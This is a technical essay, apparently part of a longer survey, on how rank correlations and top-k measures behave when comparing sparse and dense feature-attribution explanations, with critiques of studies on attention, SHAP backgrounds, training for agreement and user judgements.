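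That tau-b is also a little misleading, because it looks like a lack of relation when the two explanations completely disagree about which features matter. Two sparse explanations can have a tau-b of 1 but can't get near −1, because neither ranks its many zeros in an order the other could reverse.

The Kendall distance in *Partial rankings* (2018) treats shared ties as agreement. It adds 1 for each reversed pair and a penalty $p$ for each pair tied in only one ranking, but nothing for a pair tied in both. The two sparse loan explanations have a distance of 1 out of a possible 28, which corresponds to 0.93 on tau's scale. Counting shared ties as agreement makes sense if a zero means a feature has no effect, because the two methods then agree that all five features are irrelevant. If LIME left those features out only because the user asked for three, the agreement comes from the number of features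 requested.

In Spearman's rho, tied features usually get their average rank. The five zeros would otherwise occupy ranks 4 to 8, so each gets rank 6, and rho is 0.97.

Rank-biased overlap depends much less on how ties are broken than tau does, because it gives less weight to lower ranks. With $p = 0.875$ and extrapolation, the two sparse explanations score between 0.87 and 0.95, with an average of 0.89 over random orders, whereas their tau ranges from 0.21 to 0.93. Urbano notes that researchers usually report only the average over random orders, but here the bounds show that the order of the zeros hardly affects rank-biased overlap.

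### Zeros among the top features

Ties also affect top-k measures when k is larger than the number of nonzero scores. Each sparse loan explanation has three nonzero features, leaving two places to fill at k = 5. Breaking ties by column order adds the same two features to both explanations, so feature agreement is 1. If two of the five zero-scored features are drawn at random for each explanation, the explanations share an average of 0.8 added features, and feature agreement averages 0.76. If zero-scored features don't count as top features, feature agreement is 0.60.

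These scores show only that the two explanations share three features. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping k no larger than the number of nonzero attributions in either explanation, or by calculating the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of features with nonzero attributions, which is 1 here.

Sign agreement is also ambiguous because zero is neither positive nor negative. In many programming libraries, the sign function returns 0 for a score of zero, so two zeros match. The sparse explanations then have a sign agreement of 1 at k = 5 with ties in column order. If a zero can never match, sign agreement is 0.60. A program that only tests whether a score is greater than zero treats zero as negative, so it would count −0.10 in one explanation and 0 in the other as a match.

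Suppose only A is sparse. At k = 4, account age has a score of zero in A and enters A's top four only because it comes next in column order. B gives it +0.09. The sign function treats zero and a positive score as a mismatch, so sign agreement is 0.75. The dense originals also score 0.75, but there the two methods disagree about whether account age helps the applicant.

### One sparse and one dense explanation

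Users often compare a sparse attribution like A with a dense one like B, for example when they limit LIME to three features and compare it with SHAP. There are still 17 concordant pairs and one discordant pair, but the ten pairs of zeros are now tied only in A. Tau-b is therefore 16/√(18 × 28) = 0.71.

Even a perfect match could not score 1. If B had ordered debt and years in the job as A does, all 18 pairs that A orders would be concordant, and tau-b would be 18/√(18 × 28) = 0.80. In general, if $w$ is the share of pairs tied in the sparse explanation and the dense one has no ties, then

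$$\tau_b \le \sqrt{1 - w}$$

Spearman's rho also has a limit, which is 0.87 for sparse A and dense B, where the measured value is 0.85. The limit for tau-b falls quickly as the share of zeros in the sparse list grows. The table applies to long lists, where $w$ is roughly the square of the share of zeros.

| Share of features with a score of zero | Highest possible tau-b with a dense explanation |
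|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 75% | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.31 |
| 99% | 0.14 |

A tau-b of 0.30 would be weak agreement between two dense explanations, but close to perfect between a dense one and one with 95% zeros. Dividing by the limit corrects for this. For the loan application, the result is 0.71/0.80 = 0.89, which equals $(C - D)/(C + D)$. This is Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which uses only the pairs that both explanations order.

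Setting a tail to zero does not always lower tau-b. It lowers the limit, but it also removes the pairs in the tail from the numerator, which helps if the two explanations disagreed there. If $\tau$ is the original score and $t$ is the tau within the tail alone, the new score is

$$\frac{\tau - w\,t}{\sqrt{1 - w}}$$

For A and B, $\tau$ is 0.50 and $t$ is −0.20 among the five features set to zero, so tau-b rises from 0.50 to 0.71. Tau-b would have fallen if the two explanations had agreed on these five features as well as they did on the rest.

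### Does sparse attention lower agreement?

This calculation matters for a well-known result about attention. Meister and colleagues tested whether sparse attention is a better guide to the words that influence a model's prediction. They trained a BiLSTM and a small Transformer, with either softmax or sparsemax attention, on three of the datasets Jain and Wallace used. They then calculated tau-b between the attention weights and the same two importance scores Jain and Wallace used, gradients and leave-one-out scores, which are both dense.

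They report that sparsity reduced the correlation. Their main evidence comes from IMDB, where the correlation tended to fall as they made attention sparser with an adjustable version of sparsemax. The results for softmax and ordinary sparsemax on all three datasets are more mixed. The table lists these results from the highest softmax correlation to the lowest.

| Model | Dataset | Importance score | Softmax | Sparsemax |
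|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | SST | gradient | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Transformer | IMDB | gradient | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Transformer | 20 Newsgroups | gradient | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| BiLSTM | IMDB | gradient | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| BiLSTM | SST | leave-one-out | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Transformer | SST | leave-one-out | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| BiLSTM | IMDB | leave-one-out | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| BiLSTM | SST | gradient | 0.25 | 0.45 |
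| BiLSTM | 20 Newsgroups | gradient | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Transformer | IMDB | leave-one-out | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| BiLSTM | 20 Newsgroups | leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Transformer | 20 Newsgroups | leave-one-out | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The correlation fell in seven comparisons and rose in five. It fell in every case where the softmax correlation was above 0.30 and rose in every case where it was 0.25 or less. Tau-b would produce roughly this pattern. Where attention closely matches the importance scores throughout the text, zeros remove many concordant pairs and lower the limit on the correlation. Where the match is poor, they mostly remove noise. Chance differences between separately trained models could also contribute, since unusually high or low values tend to be followed by less extreme ones.

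The measure could explain even the largest fall, from 0.67 to 0.44. Suppose sparsemax set 80% of the words in a review to zero, which makes about 64% of the pairs ties. If softmax attention had a tau of 0.63 with the gradient on those pairs and 0.73 on the rest, its overall tau would be 0.67. Replacing the 80% with zeros would alone give a tau-b of 0.44. The real share of zeros may be different, so this doesn't prove that the fall is an artefact. Comparing the words with nonzero attention to an equal number of words with the largest gradients would avoid the problem.

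Ties raise another of Meister and colleagues' correlations, the one between attention weights and the gradients of the internal vectors they apply to, one for each word position. In the BiLSTM, this correlation was 0.77 to 0.80 with softmax and 0.97 to 0.98 with sparsemax. If the model uses the vectors only through their attention-weighted sum, a vector with zero attention also has a gradient of zero, so the zeros match automatically. With 90% zeros, tau-b would be about 0.95 even if the order of the remaining vectors were random.

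Their main argument does not depend on these changes. With softmax, which does not produce such ties, the BiLSTM's attention already correlated much better with the importance of the internal vectors than with that of the words. Meister and colleagues also measured how far each internal vector mixes information from different words, using normalised entropy, which is 0 if a single word determines the vector and 1 if all words influence it equally. The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, so a word can still have influence when the vector at its position has zero weight.

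The evidence that sparsity makes this worse is weaker. The entropy was slightly lower with sparsemax than with softmax in five of six comparisons, so fewer words influenced each vector. Meister and colleagues also write that the importance of the words for the prediction became more evenly spread as attention became sparser. But the correlations they report between this spread and the sparsity setting are negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. They define a higher setting as sparser attention, so either the signs or the interpretation must be wrong.

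Other studies found benefits from sparse attention. Neely and colleagues cite Treviso and Martins (2020), who found that sparse attention, which chose a different number of words for each text, conveyed the reasons for a decision better than a fixed five or ten words did. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) used tasks in which the relevant part of the input is known, and counted how often its attention weight exceeded a threshold. Sparsemax improved this figure by more than 10%. The test may favour sparse attention, because concentrating the weights raises the top one. However, penalties that reduced the entropy of the attention weights brought no improvement, so concentration alone does not explain the gain.

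### A rank for features that are not listed

A sparse explanation can also be treated as a top-k list where the ranks of the remaining features are unknown. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) studies how to compare such lists from search engines, which show only their first results. One of its measures adapts Spearman's footrule, the sum of the absolute differences in rank, by placing every item missing from a list at the same position $\ell$, below all the listed items.

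The choice of $\ell$ determines how much a missing item costs. Fagin and colleagues call $k+1$ a natural choice and use it in their own experiments. They did not assume that anyone knows how many pages a search engine could return. With attributions, the total number of features $N$ is known, so each unlisted feature can get the average of the remaining ranks:

$$\ell = \frac{N + k + 1}{2}$$

Levi-Yosefi and colleagues use this version. They divide the footrule distance by $kN$, its value for two lists with no features in common, and subtract the result from 1. For the top three of the eight loan features, $\ell$ is 6. Debt and years in the job each differ by one rank between A and B, so the similarity is 1 − 2/24 = 0.92. The table compares the two choices of $\ell$.

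| Lists | Unlisted features at k + 1 | Unlisted features at the average remaining rank |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, top 3 of 8 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| A and C, top 3 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| The same top 7 of 140, in reverse order | 0.57 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the average remaining rank is 74, so a missing feature reduces measured agreement far more than any change of order within the top seven. For short lists from a large set, this version is therefore almost the same as feature agreement, even though it appears to compare ranks.

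Its chance level is

$$\frac{k}{N} - \frac{k^2 - 1}{3N^2}$$

which is about 0.19 when k covers 20% of a long list, but 0.67 when it covers the whole list. A similarity of 0.68 is clear agreement in the first case and no better than chance in the second.

### Agreement on database columns

Levi-Yosefi and colleagues applied this measure to four databases with 21 to 140 columns and to two kinds of neural network. They tested the two Shapley estimates, a method that replaces one column at a time with a fixed value, and Mask Learning, which searches for a small set of columns that preserves the predictions. Mask Learning penalises the sum of its scores to make them sparse, so comparing it with the other three methods is a recent test of sparse against dense attributions.

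Agreement was higher when the models predicted quantities than when they predicted classes. Each database had one task of each type, so the number of columns cannot explain the difference. For quantities, agreement rose with k, but so does the level expected by chance, from close to zero for a few columns to 0.67 for all columns. The two Shapley estimates diverged at larger k despite this trend, which makes their divergence more notable.

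Replacing one column at a time often gave rankings similar to the Shapley estimates, and ran a median of 9.3 times faster than KernelSHAP. Mask Learning frequently differed from all three. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues suggest this is because Mask Learning evaluates sets of columns instead of individual contributions and replaces missing values differently.

Ties could also explain part of the difference. Despite its penalty, Mask Learning gave many columns the maximum score of 1 when the models predicted quantities, so its ties were at the top of the list. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues broke ties alphabetically when choosing the top k columns. For a model that predicts the finishing positions of Formula 1 drivers, every method gave its highest score to the drivers' past finishing positions, but Mask Learning listed that column fourth because three others with the same score came earlier in the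 alphabet. Renaming a column could therefore change the measured agreement at k = 1.

Their treatment of nearly equal scores is more useful. They give tied columns their average rank, following *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties*, a paper by Fagin and others on database fields with few distinct values. They count scores as tied if they differ by no more than 1% of the method's full range of scores. For the loan application, 1% is only about 0.004, so the tail features in A and B would keep their order. A 10% threshold would tie the four tail features in both explanations and raise tau-b from 0.50 to 0.91.

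Variation between repeated runs is a better basis for a tie threshold than an arbitrary figure such as 1% or 10%, because it shows which differences in score a method can reproduce. If savings and loan length regularly swap ranks when the same method is rerun, treating them as tied loses no reliable information.

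## What agreement is taken to show

The agreement measure people need depends on why they are calculating it. A loan officer who sees the four leading reasons for a decision needs a warning if two explanations conflict. Sign agreement at k = 4 suits that purpose, and it is 0.75 for A and B because they conflict over account age. An engineer checking whether a method is stable compares two of its runs on the same prediction. If A and B were two such runs, a user who reads the top three features would see the same three in a different order, so at k = 3 feature agreement would be 1 and rank agreement 0.33.

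In both cases only the comparison itself matters. The loan officer has a problem when two explanations give account age opposite signs, whichever is right. Researchers who test a new method against older ones, however, treat agreement as evidence of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed. Jain and Wallace judged attention weights this way, and Neely and colleagues call the practice "agreement as evaluation".

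### One true ranking or several

Jukić and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a given decision, so when two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. They apply this even to texts that contain several good reasons for the right answer. People might find more than one explanation of such a text convincing, but a single model should still have only one.

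Neely and colleagues doubt that one ideal ranking exists. A ranking of words may capture only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings could all be faithful. If so, a method can do poorly in a comparison without being wrong, and a rank correlation measures only how similar two rankings are.

Two attribution methods can rank the same model's features differently and both be correct. Suppose a model adds 0.03 to its output for every year in the current job and 0.01 for every year of account age. An applicant has spent 2 years in the job and has a 9-year-old account. The plain gradient measures the effect of one additional year, so it ranks years in the job first, with 0.03 against 0.01. Gradient times input measures what each feature adds to this applicant's output compared with zero years, so it ranks account age first, with 0.09 against 0.06.

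The claim is therefore false as Jukić and colleagues state it, but a narrower version is true. Fixing the quantity to be measured, including any baseline, also fixes the correct scores. Neely and colleagues used the same baseline, a padding token, wherever a method needed one, yet Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, two approximations of the same Shapley values, were almost uncorrelated on DistilBERT. At least one of them must have approximated those values poorly there, even though several different rankings can be faithful.

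Neely and colleagues also confuse how plausible an explanation looks to people with what the model computes. They point out that people may not know how to rank the words in a pair of contradictory sentences, but that uncertainty does not show that the model's computation supports several rankings. In one of their examples, DistilBERT compares the sentences "But there are many more who still need our help" and "10,000 people still need our help". The methods highlight different words, with an average tau of 0.05. This result is equally consistent with several faithful explanations and with several bad ones.

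They advise trying various methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the task, alongside other diagnostic tests. This works for finding explanations that users can follow, but is risky as a test of faithfulness. If the loan model relied mostly on the number of dependants, a faithful explanation would rank that feature first, and a loan officer might reject the explanation even though the fault lies with the model.

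### What low and high agreement imply

Suppose that there is one correct ranking. Low agreement then limits how good the methods can be. If $n$ methods have an average Spearman's rho of $c$ with one another, their average rho with any single ranking, including the correct one, satisfies

$$\bar\rho_{\text{correct}} \le \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n}}$$

Methods that barely agree with each other can all be fairly close to the correct ranking, as long as their errors differ. The mean tau of 0.11 that Neely and colleagues measured on DistilBERT corresponds to a rho of about 0.16. Two methods that agree at this level could each have a rho as high as 0.76 with the correct ranking, and three could average up to 0.66.

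High agreement does not guarantee that the rankings are correct. Two methods that always ranked the features in column order would agree perfectly on every prediction. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that using agreement as a test assumes that most methods are close to the truth, "an assumption that we cannot verify". They argue that agreement still adds credibility when combined with other tests. This argument is reasonable for methods that work in different ways, since they are less likely to make the same mistake. It is much weaker for a pair like Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, where one is built on the other.

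### Stable explanations that miss the reference

Hwang and colleagues found a clear case of high agreement without accuracy in their SHAP experiments. K-Means replaces SHAP's 100 randomly drawn background rows with one row for each of 100 clusters of training rows, rounding every value to the nearest one observed for that feature. The resulting rows may contain combinations of values that no real borrower has, but they hardly change between runs, so the explanations hardly change either.

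The team compared the stable explanations with a reference that used all 36,000 training rows of Give Me Some Credit. The reference had no sampling noise because it covered every combination of the ten features being present or absent. The explanations' top three features differed from the reference's top three in 78% to 90% of the comparisons, depending on the kind of model.

The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison because the trees' outputs in the sampled and reference runs matched apart from rounding. K-Means produced a different top three from the reference 89% of the time, compared with 6% for random rows and 16% for CTE, which selects real rows that together resemble the whole dataset. For some neural networks, the outputs in the two runs did not quite match, so the background may not account for the whole difference from the reference.

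An engineer who looked only at agreement between runs would have chosen K-Means, the worst of the three by this standard. Averaging over several runs would not help, because K-Means makes nearly the same error each time, whereas the errors from random rows partly cancel out. Euclidean distance would not have revealed the problem, because the average distance from the reference with K-Means was 0.026 to 0.051, well below the threshold of 0.125, though three to eight times the distance with random rows.

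Hwang and colleagues do not call the K-Means explanations wrong, because a different background defines different Shapley values. The explanations can therefore be accurate for a slightly different quantity. But a bank that uses K-Means to save computing time presumably wants to approximate the values for its full data, and the explanations are inaccurate for that purpose.

### Training a model so that explanations agree

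Schwarzschild and colleagues treat agreement as something to build into the model. They train a neural network to predict accurately and, at the same time, to make two explanation methods give similar results. If $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction error, training minimises

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\left(\mu\,\rho + (1-\mu)\,r\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rho between the two explanations, with features ranked by absolute value, and $r$ is Pearson's r between the raw scores. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of agreement relative to accuracy, and $\mu$ divides the agreement term between the two correlations. Schwarzschild and colleagues print a plus sign before the second term, but minimising that expression would reward disagreement, so they almost certainly meant a minus sign.

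Both correlations are included because either can miss a kind of agreement that people care about. In one example, two explanations have a rho of 1.00 but an r of −0.83. In another, r is 1.00 while the ranks differ widely. Most experiments set $\mu$ to 0.75, which gives rho more weight than r. Training used a smooth approximation to the ranks.

The two methods in the training objective were the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Schwarzschild and colleagues then measured agreement on test data between all pairs of six methods, including LIME and SHAP. They report improvements in all six of Krishna and colleagues' measures, which are feature agreement, rank agreement, sign agreement, signed rank agreement, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement. On California Housing, for instance, pairwise rank agreement changed as follows when $\lambda$ was 0.5.

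| Pair of methods | Ordinary training | Training for agreement | Equivalent change in tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient and Integrated Gradients | 87% | 96% | 0.74 to 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad and LIME | 56% | 79% | 0.12 to 0.58 |

The second row is more impressive because neither method was part of the training objective and their agreement started close to the 50% expected by chance.

The drop in accuracy was small in percentage points. A fairer measure compares the drop with the network's lead over the simple linear model that the bank could use instead, because a network that is no more accurate than a linear model has lost its main advantage. The last column gives the share of that lead lost at $\lambda$ = 0.5.

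| Dataset | Linear model | Network, ordinary training | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | Share of lead lost at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% | 1% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% | 51% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% | 15% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues write that accuracy stays well above that of linear models even for high values of $\lambda$. This is true of Bank Marketing and Electricity, but on California Housing the lead shrinks to less than a percentage point at $\lambda$ = 0.75. The network's accuracy there was 80.3%, below the linear model's, when the agreement term used only Pearson's r and $\lambda$ was 0.5.

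### Checks for trivial agreement

Methods could also agree because the trained network makes all their explanations uninformative. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked for this by repeating their random-column test, in which half of the features were random, on networks trained for agreement. The table gives the percentage of explanations with at least one random column in the top five, before and after this training, with $\lambda$ again at 0.5.

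| Method | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.4 → 25.1 | 22.6 → 21.2 | 11.8 → 9.1 |
| SHAP | 17.1 → 12.0 | 8.7 → 20.4 | 16.0 → 9.5 |
| Plain gradient | 1.1 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 4.0 → 1.7 |
| Gradient times input | 43.2 → 34.9 | 24.8 → 25.9 | 15.8 → 8.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 6.8 → 3.1 |

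On two datasets the explanations improved or stayed the same, which is good evidence against trivial agreement. On California Housing, five of the six methods got worse, and SHAP's rate more than doubled. Schwarzschild and colleagues see no systematic increase across the datasets, which is fair, but California Housing is also the dataset where training for agreement reduced the network's lead the most. The test is also limited, because an explanation can keep random columns out of its top five and still rank the real features in the wrong order.

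Another possibility is that the training simply makes the network more linear. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path to the input, and the easiest way to make that average match the gradient at the input is to make the gradient the same everywhere. This applies only to versions of Integrated Gradients that don't multiply by the distance from the baseline, since with that multiplication the method can disagree with the plain gradient even on a linear model. Schwarzschild and colleagues appear to have used a version without the multiplication, because their Integrated Gradients results in the table are much closer to those of the plain gradient than to those of gradient times input.

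To measure linearity, they took flat slices through the data and tested how well a linear function could reproduce the network's output on each slice. The fit improved as $\lambda$ increased. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also made networks more linear but barely improved agreement. The training therefore makes networks more linear, but this alone does not explain the gain in agreement.

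The gain comes from changing the model, so it isn't evidence of which explanation of the original network was right. A bank that trains a network for agreement between two methods also can't use their agreement as an independent check afterwards, because the training aimed to produce it. Schwarzschild and colleagues claim only the practical benefit that a user's choice of method matters less if the methods agree. The tying penalty of Jukić and colleagues has the same limitation. It lowered test F1 by three points on two of the four BiLSTM datasets and by at most one point on DistilBERT.

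### Comparing explanations with known attributions

Testing faithfulness directly requires knowing the correct scores. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, calls agreement between methods a circular test and instead generates data from known formulas. Each of the three artificial tasks has 20 features, but only five or six affect the outcome. The formula gives the correct attribution for each row, and Katakam compares it with the explanations of a neural network trained on the data.

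AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, is a form of gradient times input that first filters the gradient to keep mainly the directions in which the model's output varies consistently across the training data. The table compares it with SHAP and LIME. Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and unfiltered gradient times input, did not lead on any measure. Top-k precision is feature agreement with the correct attribution. Noise mass is the share of the total score that goes to irrelevant features.

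| Task | Method | Spearman's rho | Top-k precision | Noise mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.895 | 0.066 |
| | LIME | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.172 |
| | SHAP | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 |
| Sparse nonlinear | AGOP-IxG | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.244 |
| | SHAP | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.409 |
| | LIME | 0.358 | 0.423 | 0.619 |
| Interaction | AGOP-IxG | 0.534 | 0.521 | 0.402 |
| | SHAP | 0.466 | 0.478 | 0.496 |
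| | LIME | 0.230 | 0.367 | 0.629 |

The best method depends on the measure in two of the three tasks. AGOP-IxG is best by rho on all three, but LIME leads by top-k precision on the linear task and SHAP on the sparse one. Katakam repeated each experiment with four random seeds, and these narrow leads are no larger than the typical variation between seeds. The results show that the choice of measure can change which method ranks first when scores are close, but they do not establish that LIME or SHAP is better at finding the top features.

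Ties make some of the comparisons between methods closer than they look. In the linear task, 15 of the 20 features have a correct score of zero, so an explanation without ties can reach a rho of at most 0.76, and a rho of 0.707 is close to that maximum. In the sparse task, the formula for each class uses only two or three features. If the correct attribution refers to one class, as it does in the linear task, two or three of the "correct" top five features have a score of zero and are included only to fill the list. SHAP's lead of 0.001 in top-k precision is then meaningless. Noise mass, which uses the sizes of the scores, separates the same two methods clearly.

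Even when the formula is known, the correct ranking depends on how attribution is defined. One class in the interaction task has the score $x_0x_1 + x_2$. Katakam defines the correct attribution as each derivative multiplied by the feature's value, which gives scores of 3, 3 and 2 for a row with $x_0 = 1.5$, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 2$. Shapley values split the product between the first two features, which gives 1.5, 1.5 and 2 if the features are independent with an average of zero. The third feature therefore ranks last under Katakam's definition but first under Shapley values. SHAP's lower score on this task may partly reflect this difference in definition rather than an error.

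The formula also describes the data, and the trained network may not follow it exactly. Katakam leaves out rows that the network classified wrongly, which reduces the problem. But the network fitted all of its training data, including deliberately noisy labels, so it may have learned to use irrelevant features. A faithful explanation would then assign those features some importance and score lower as a result.

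On real data, Katakam used ROAR, which removes the features a method ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much its accuracy falls. AGOP-IxG came last of the five methods on Adult Income, but the differences were small, and ROAR tests an average ranking for the whole dataset rather than individual explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* shows that measures of faithfulness can also contradict one another when applied to explanations of individual predictions on tabular data.

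### How people judge a pair of explanations

A score meant to warn users should match what users regard as a conflict. Krishna and colleagues collected such judgements in an online study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twenty had used explanation methods in their work. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for predictions by the COMPAS neural network, shown as bar charts of all seven features. The colour of each bar showed the attribution's sign and the length showed its size, so participants could use any of the information the scores use.

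| Judgement | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Completely agree | 4% |
| Mostly agree | 28% |
| Mostly disagree | 50% |
| Completely disagree | 18% |

About two-thirds of the responses saw more disagreement than agreement. Krishna and colleagues picked the 15 pairs to cover various levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how often explanations conflict in practice. The responses do show that people rarely regard two explanations as equivalent, since only about five of the roughly 125 were "completely agree".

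When participants saw any disagreement, even if they had answered "mostly agree", they also had to say which explanation they would rely on or answer "it depends". Opinions were split on most pairs, but those who chose a method often chose the same one. They picked KernelSHAP 67% of the time, presumably counting only the pairs that included it. Krishna and colleagues classified 86% of the responses about resolving disagreements as arbitrary rules, such as relying on a favourite method, or not knowing what to do. A warning that two explanations conflict is therefore of limited use unless the user can find out why.

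The percentages do not show which of the six measures best predicts the judgements. A study could test this by calculating every measure for each pair and comparing the results with the average judgement. Fifteen pairs would be too few, because even a correlation of 0.70 between a measure and the judgements would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.29 to 0.89, which would include the correlations of most of the other measures. A better study would use many more pairs and choose ones on which the measures conflict. For example, feature agreement and rank agreement conflict on the top three features of A and B, so people's answers would show which of the two is closer to how they read an explanation.
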